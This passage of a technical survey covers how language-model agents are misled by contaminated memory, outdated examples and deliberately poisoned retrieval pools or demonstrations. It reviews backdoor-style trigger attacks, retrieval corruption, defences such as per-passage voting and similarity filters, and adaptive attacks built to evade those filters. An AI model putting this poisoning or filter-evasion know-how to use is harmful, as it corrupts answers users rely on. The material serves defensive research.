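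The effect of deleting records also depends on how accurately the results are judged. In Xiong and colleagues' tests of a network agent, deleting records that led to poor results raised accuracy from 63.33% to 67.67% when the system had access to the right answers, but lowered it from 60.67% to 53.08% when a language model judged the results.

A lesson drawn from a correct answer can still cause errors on later tasks. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent asked to find code repositories with more than 100 stars. The correct answer was "N/A", and the software that wrote the lessons had access to it. The stored lesson was to answer "N/A" if nothing qualified. The agent then gave that answer in three related tasks that did have qualifying repositories, and failed all eight attempts at each. After a change to the software, the lesson described how to sort the repositories and check their stars, and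 all 24 attempts succeeded. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) reviews other work on chance successes and on evaluators' mistakes that ended up in an agent's memory.

Human review avoids many of these problems, but the evidence for it comes mostly from simulations. The "right answer" rows in the table for Xiong and colleagues simulate a reviewer who checks every attempt and never makes a mistake, which few teams could afford.

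### Entries that were right when the agent stored them

A filter applied when an entry is stored cannot catch an entry that becomes wrong later. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small calendar, task and mail services that changed without warning. For example, a calendar renamed its "attendees" field to "guests" but still accepted requests with the old name and saved the event with no participants. In other cases, priority 1 changed from the highest to the lowest. This is posterior drift over time, since the same request now has a different right answer.

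When the documentation did not explain what the values meant, six models succeeded on 63% of tasks with no earlier example, 100% with a current one and 23% with an outdated one. With complete documentation, models succeeded 88% to 100% of the time without an example and 26% to 49% with an outdated one. Having an example made models stop checking the documentation, which they searched in at most 6% of runs with an example and, depending on the kind of change, in up to 100% without one.

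Success with outdated examples fell from 46% with one earlier task in the conversation to 26% with ten. When the agent instead retrieved notes it had written after the earlier task, outdated notes still lowered its success rate by 20 to 30 points, compared with 53 points for a full record of the task in the conversation.

Telling the models that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. Placing an instruction to read the documentation next to the request raised it to 99%, but had almost no effect when the documentation lacked the answer. Checking the saved result after each action helped in both cases, with success rates of 91% when the documentation had the answer and 69% when it did not, but it took two to three times as many model calls.

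## Deliberately altered pools

The errors described so far came from carelessness, misunderstanding or the model itself. Someone who can edit a pool may also alter entries on purpose. Careless errors are usually spread across many subjects, but this person can choose to alter only entries close to the queries they want answered wrongly. For a given number of altered entries, this is the worst case of contamination.

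### Retrieval multiplied by influence

An altered entry has no effect until the retriever puts it into a prompt. The damage it does is therefore a product:

$$\text{loss in accuracy} = P(\text{entry retrieved}) \times \text{loss once it is in the prompt}$$

Suppose someone mislabels 50 of the film website's 10,000 reviews. With five random demonstrations per prompt, only about 2.5% of prompts would contain a mislabelled review. But if those 50 are half of the pool's 100 sarcastic reviews, a retriever that matches sarcastic queries with sarcastic reviews would return two or three mislabelled ones out of five for those queries, and hardly ever return one for other queries. If 1% of queries are sarcastic, getting them all wrong would lower overall accuracy by at most one point, so a test on ordinary queries could easily miss the damage.

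The influence of a retrieved example can also be large, because a single close example with a wrong label often decides the answer. Researchers have mostly measured retrieval and influence separately. In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025) concentrate on the retrieval system, which they tested in 225 set-ups, while most work on demonstrations concerns influence.

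### Altered queries and altered demonstrations

Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, measured the separate effects of altering the query, the demonstrations and the pool. They gave Llama-2-7B eight demonstrations on six classification datasets, choosing them at random or with one of three retrievers (BM25 and two embedding networks). They report the share of accuracy lost, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%. The table averages results over the six datasets and the three retrievers.

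| What changed | Loss with random examples (%) | Loss with retrieved examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the query (average of three methods) | 59.0 | 54.6 |
| Wording of the demonstrations | 24.1 | 30.1 |
| Labels of the demonstrations | 88.8 | 90.2 |
| Labels of the demonstrations, second version | 59.8 | 54.7 |
| Half of the pool, replaced with off-topic examples | 4.0 | 5.5 |

Retrieval helped against altered queries. Yu and colleagues report a 4.87-point advantage for their best retriever, which grew as they added demonstrations. They suggest that similar examples give the model evidence that does not depend on the altered words.

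Retrieved examples made the model 6 points more sensitive to changes in the demonstrations' wording. The evidence on labels is mixed. The abstract reports a 2-point increase in losses from altered demonstrations, but the average over the three demonstration tests in the table is only 0.8 points. In the second label test, retrieval did better by about 5 points, entirely because of TREC, the question-sorting task, where the loss was 40.6% with random examples and about 8% with retrieved ones. On the other five datasets, the losses were level.

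The demonstration tests altered examples that were already in the prompt, so they measure how much an altered example influences the prediction but not whether it would be retrieved. Their changes were also selected to flip each answer, which is why altered labels pushed accuracy far below chance. Someone who can edit only the pool must do so before knowing the exact query, and would probably do less damage. The pool test covers both retrieval and influence, but its off-topic replacements were not chosen to be retrieved. None of the five tests therefore measures the case in the sarcasm example.

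Adding demonstrations does not protect against this kind of alteration. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) found that altering only the demonstrations can mislead a model, and that the problem can get worse as more are added. Extra examples help in the vote calculation because most of them are right, but when every example can be altered, a longer prompt gives an attacker more text to change.

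Larger and newer models were only partly protected. Yu and colleagues found that most of the alterations still worked on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Alterations made for one model usually lowered the accuracy of others of similar size by 15% to 40%, though changes to the wording of demonstrations did not carry over. Losses were about 6 points smaller for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 than for the 13-billion-parameter version. He, Xu and colleagues found in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* that altered demonstrations also lowered the performance of GPT-4.

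Yu and colleagues also tried altering the pool to make the system more robust. They added reworded copies of stored examples with their correct labels, so that a query altered in a similar way would find a similar example. They allowed at most one version of each example in a prompt, because otherwise the versions crowded out everything else. On RTE, a test of whether one text follows from another, the average loss from altered queries fell from 74.1% to 63.0% with BM25. With one embedding network it fell from 88.2% to 58.5%, slightly below the 60.5% for a model retrained on altered examples. However, the added copies used the same three kinds of alteration as the test queries, and the method does not address altered labels. The paper's description of the pool is also inconsistent, reporting 7,293 distinct examples from a dataset that has 2,489.

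### A clean and an altered reading of the task

The studies above show that altered demonstrations work but don't explain why. *ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for one common form of attack, in which the altered demonstrations teach the model to give a chosen wrong answer whenever an input has a certain feature. The model should still answer other inputs correctly, so ordinary testing would not reveal the attack.

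They assume that the model learns two readings of the task from such a prompt, a clean one and an altered one, and mixes their predictions according to how well each fits the examples. If $R$ is the weight of the clean reading divided by the weight of the altered one, their bound is

$$P(\text{chosen wrong answer}) \le \frac{1}{1+R}, \qquad R \propto \frac{P(\text{clean})}{P(\text{altered})} \times r_a^{\,n_a} \times r_c^{\,n_c}$$

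The fraction compares the two readings before the model receives any examples. There are $n_a$ altered demonstrations and $n_c$ clean ones. Each $r$ is the probability of an example's label under the clean reading divided by its probability under the altered reading, so $r_a$ is below 1 and $r_c$ is at least 1. Bigelow and colleagues weigh evidence in the same way in their account of reversed labels.

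Suppose the clean reading starts out 50 times as probable as the altered one, and each altered example is nine times as probable under the altered reading ($r_a = 1/9$). Three altered examples lower $R$ to 0.07 and raise the bound to 94%. If $r_c$ is 2, adding six clean examples multiplies $R$ by 64 and lowers the bound to 19%. If $r_c$ is 1.5, the bound falls only to 56%.

If $r_c$ is exactly 1, which is a natural case, clean examples do not help. An altered reading such as "do the usual task, except when the feature is present" predicts the right label for every input without the feature, so ordinary examples fit it as well as they fit the clean reading. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer clean examples that resemble the altered ones, because these are more likely to distinguish the two readings.

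The proof of the bound assumes that the weights of the two readings are independent, but if there are only two readings, their weights add up to 1, so each determines the other. Under the paper's remaining assumptions, $1/(1+R)$ is the average probability of the wrong answer over many queries, and individual queries can exceed it. For example, if the altered reading has a weight of 0.2 for one query and 0.8 for another, the average is 0.5, but the second query gets the wrong answer 80% of the time.

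The defence adds clean examples to the prompt. Half are those most similar to the suspect demonstrations, and half are those whose correct label the model predicts most confidently. The table shows, before and after the defence, how often queries with the feature got the chosen wrong answer and the accuracy on ordinary queries.

| Model and dataset | Chosen wrong answer (%) | Accuracy on ordinary queries (%) |
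|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, SST-2 | 92.2 → 36.0 | 78.3 → 77.3 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, AGNews | 94.8 → 15.2 | 69.3 → 58.6 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B, AGNews | 20.4 → 9.3 | 69.1 → 51.9 |
| OPT-66B, SST-2 | 100.0 → 76.4 | 87.6 → 68.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 47.6 → 17.2 | 94.7 → 94.4 |
| GPT-4o, SST-2 | 7.2 → 3.9 | 98.4 → 98.3 |

The defence helped some models considerably, but it also made some much less accurate on ordinary queries. On AGNews, GPT-NeoX lost 17 points of accuracy on ordinary queries and gave the chosen wrong answer 11 points less often on queries with the feature. Even if every avoided wrong answer became a right one, the defence would raise GPT-NeoX's overall accuracy only if more than about 60% of queries had the feature. For Llama-3-8B, 1% would be enough. On arithmetic problems with altered worked solutions, Llama-3-8B still gave the chosen wrong answer 47.5% of the time with the defence,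 compared with 69.1% without it.

On SST-2, GPT-Neo still gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer 38.5% of the time when clean examples were selected by confidence alone, and 43.9% of the time when they were selected by similarity alone. Randomly selected clean examples also helped, but less. In the formula, this means $r_c$ is above 1 even for ordinary examples, so the models may apply the altered reading less precisely than the exception rule describes. Extra examples may also dilute the altered ones in a way the formula leaves out.

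The defence needs a trusted source of clean examples outside the contaminated pool, and a team that has one could often use it instead of the pool. The defence suits cases where the user has to accept a prompt from someone else, such as a shared template. Another option is to train models to recognise when a false rule in the prompt does not apply, but this only partly worked in Li and colleagues' experiments.

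### Answering from each item separately

A different defence limits how much any one retrieved item can affect the answer. In an ordinary prompt, the model reads all the items together, so one altered item can change how it uses the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, have the model answer the query from each retrieved passage separately and then combine the answers. An altered passage can then corrupt only the answer based on it.

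With a fixed list of possible answers, the combination is a majority vote, and it comes with a guarantee. Suppose the retriever returns ten items and at most one is altered. The altered item may have pushed out the lowest-ranked honest one, so take the answers from the top nine honest items. If six are "positive" and three are "negative", the altered item can at most make the vote six to four, and "positive" wins whatever the altered item contains. If the nine split five to four, the altered item can force a tie, so there is no guarantee. In general, with $a$ altered items, the result is safe when

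$$\text{votes for the winner} - \text{votes for the runner-up} > a$$

counted among the remaining $n - a$ honest items. The guarantee holds even if the person altering the items knows the model, the defence and the query. It shows that altered items cannot change the result, not that the result is right.

To see how quickly the protection disappears, suppose there are two possible answers and each unaltered item independently leads to the right one 80% of the time.

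| Altered items among ten | Right votes needed from honest items | Queries with a guaranteed right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 9 | 91% |
| 2 | 6 of 8 | 80% |
| 3 | 6 of 7 | 58% |
| 4 | 6 of 6 | 26% |
| 5 | Impossible | 0% |

These shares are optimistic, because retrieved items resemble one another and tend to lead to the same mistakes. The limit also applies to the items in the prompt, not to the pool. A retriever can fill half of a prompt with altered entries even when they make up a very small share of the pool, as in the sarcasm example.

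Written answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of the method takes the key words from each separate answer, counts each word at most once per answer, and keeps the words that occur often enough. The model then answers the query from those words alone. If a word must occur in at least two answers to be kept, one altered passage cannot introduce a word that is missing from all the other answers. Another version adds up the model's probabilities for each possible next word across the separate prompts. No probability can exceed 1, so one altered passage can add at most 1 to a word's total.

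Xiang and colleagues tested these methods with ten web passages per query, one of them altered. On multiple-choice questions about recent news, Llama-2-7B was right 78% of the time with the vote and 79% with all the passages in one prompt. With the vote, a right answer was guaranteed for 69% of queries. On short-answer questions, the guaranteed share was only 26% to 38%, depending on the model, dataset and version. Accuracy under two known attacks was much higher than the guaranteed share. Mistral-7B, for example, was right on 72% of the news questions with the key-word version, although a right answer was guaranteed for 38%. Each dataset had at most 100 queries, so differences of a few points mean little.

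Quality drops most when the model has to read several items together. In a test on writing short biographies, Mistral-7B's quality score without any attack fell from 78.4 to between 63.4 and 71.2. Some questions cannot be answered by reading each passage separately. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither alone shows where the film's director was born. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into parts but leave testing this to later work.

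Grouping the items recovers some of the loss. With groups of three, a 7-point drop for Mistral-7B on the news questions disappeared. But ten items then make only four groups, and one altered item can spoil a whole group. There is a guarantee only if the three unaltered groups all agree, and two altered items in different groups remove it. Answering separately also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long, rather than ten times, because each prompt is much shorter.

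The guarantee also holds for demonstrations, because the reasoning behind it does not depend on what the items are. A classifier could answer the query ten times, using a different demonstration each time, and take a vote. This would probably lower accuracy, since demonstrations often work in combination. In the calendar example from Gupta and colleagues, the model needed one example to show how to schedule a meeting and another to show how to look up a manager. A single example can also fit several rules, and the model needs other examples to rule out the wrong ones.

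### Filtering what the retriever returns

When several altered items reach the prompt together, a vote fails, and it is better to remove them beforehand. Passages written to support the same false answer tend to resemble one another more than genuine passages do, and *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) uses this to filter them out. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by similarity. It then deletes the group of three or more with the best combination of relevance to the query, size and similarity among its members.

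The next table compares it with answering separately on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. Every method received the same ten candidates. Each cell gives the percentage of replies containing the chosen false answer, then the percentage containing the right one. Some replies contained both.

| Defence | Llama-2-13B, 3 altered | Llama-2-13B, 5 altered | GPT-4o, 3 altered | GPT-4o, 5 altered |
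|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 / 26 | 77 / 30 | 32 / 60 | 30 / 73 |
| Answering separately | 33 / 66 | 62 / 38 | 30 / 70 | 33 / 67 |
| GuardRAG | 3 / 86 | 6 / 88 | 6 / 92 | 8 / 84 |

Answering separately helped Llama-2 with three altered passages but much less with five, as expected from the guarantee. GuardRAG works best when more passages are altered, because it needs at least three similar passages to act and lets one or two altered ones through.

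The filter was weaker against attackers who knew how it worked. When Jiao and colleagues chose the altered passages to avoid detection, the false answer appeared in 23% of replies and accuracy was 64%. The filter also deleted 35.6% of the honest passages when given several paraphrases of correct passages and no altered ones. Accuracy was then 72%, compared with 90% on the original passages.

Papers on other recent filters report similar gains. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combined three checks and lowered the rate at which the model gave the attacker's chosen false answer from 67%, 87% and 64% on three datasets to 3%, 14% and 4%. Accuracy under attack rose from 13–33% to 58–76%. Against a stronger attack on one dataset, the false-answer rate fell only from about 74% to 27.8%.

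Such results may depend on which altered passages the test uses. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) examined 21 published evaluations of filters. In eight, the altered passages could be recognised by a surface feature they shared, and in five by their length. Twelve did not report how often the filter removed unaltered passages at the setting it used. When the researchers removed the surface feature, the retriever still returned 93% of the altered passages, but the share that one published filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. The researchers' own learned filter still scored altered passages as more suspicious than unaltered ones about 95% of the time. But after another change to the passages, it missed 98.6% of the altered ones because its fixed cut-off no longer fell between the two groups.

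A low rate of false answers can also result from a high rate of refusals. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, a November 2026 paper on building rules, reports several set-ups with no successful attacks. One layer of its defence admits only documents on an approved list, and no altered document got past it. Another layer withholds any statement it cannot confirm from the cited evidence. It withheld statements on 76% of all queries and on 73% of those with no altered documents. In one test, wrong answers fell from 15.7% to zero, but missing answers replaced them.

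Only some of this evidence applies to demonstrations. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, groups passage filters by what they check: agreement with other evidence, influence on the answer, signals inside the retriever, or the reliability of the source. Source checks, such as an approved list, should also work for demonstrations, unless someone alters an entry that is already approved. Filtering by influence is riskier because the most useful demonstration may also be the most influential, and so could be removed.

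Filters that compare texts are the least likely to transfer to demonstrations. Someone can alter a demonstration by changing only its label, which leaves no change in the review for the filter to detect. Honest demonstrations also resemble one another because the retriever selects them for their similarity to the same query. GuardRAG's drop from 90% to 72% with honest paraphrases may therefore be a better guide to how it would perform on demonstrations than its results on altered passages. A filter for demonstrations has to judge whether each label fits its input, as the scores of Liang and colleagues do. Their tests used wrong answers generated without regard to the filter, so they do not show how well such scores would work against answers chosen to pass it.
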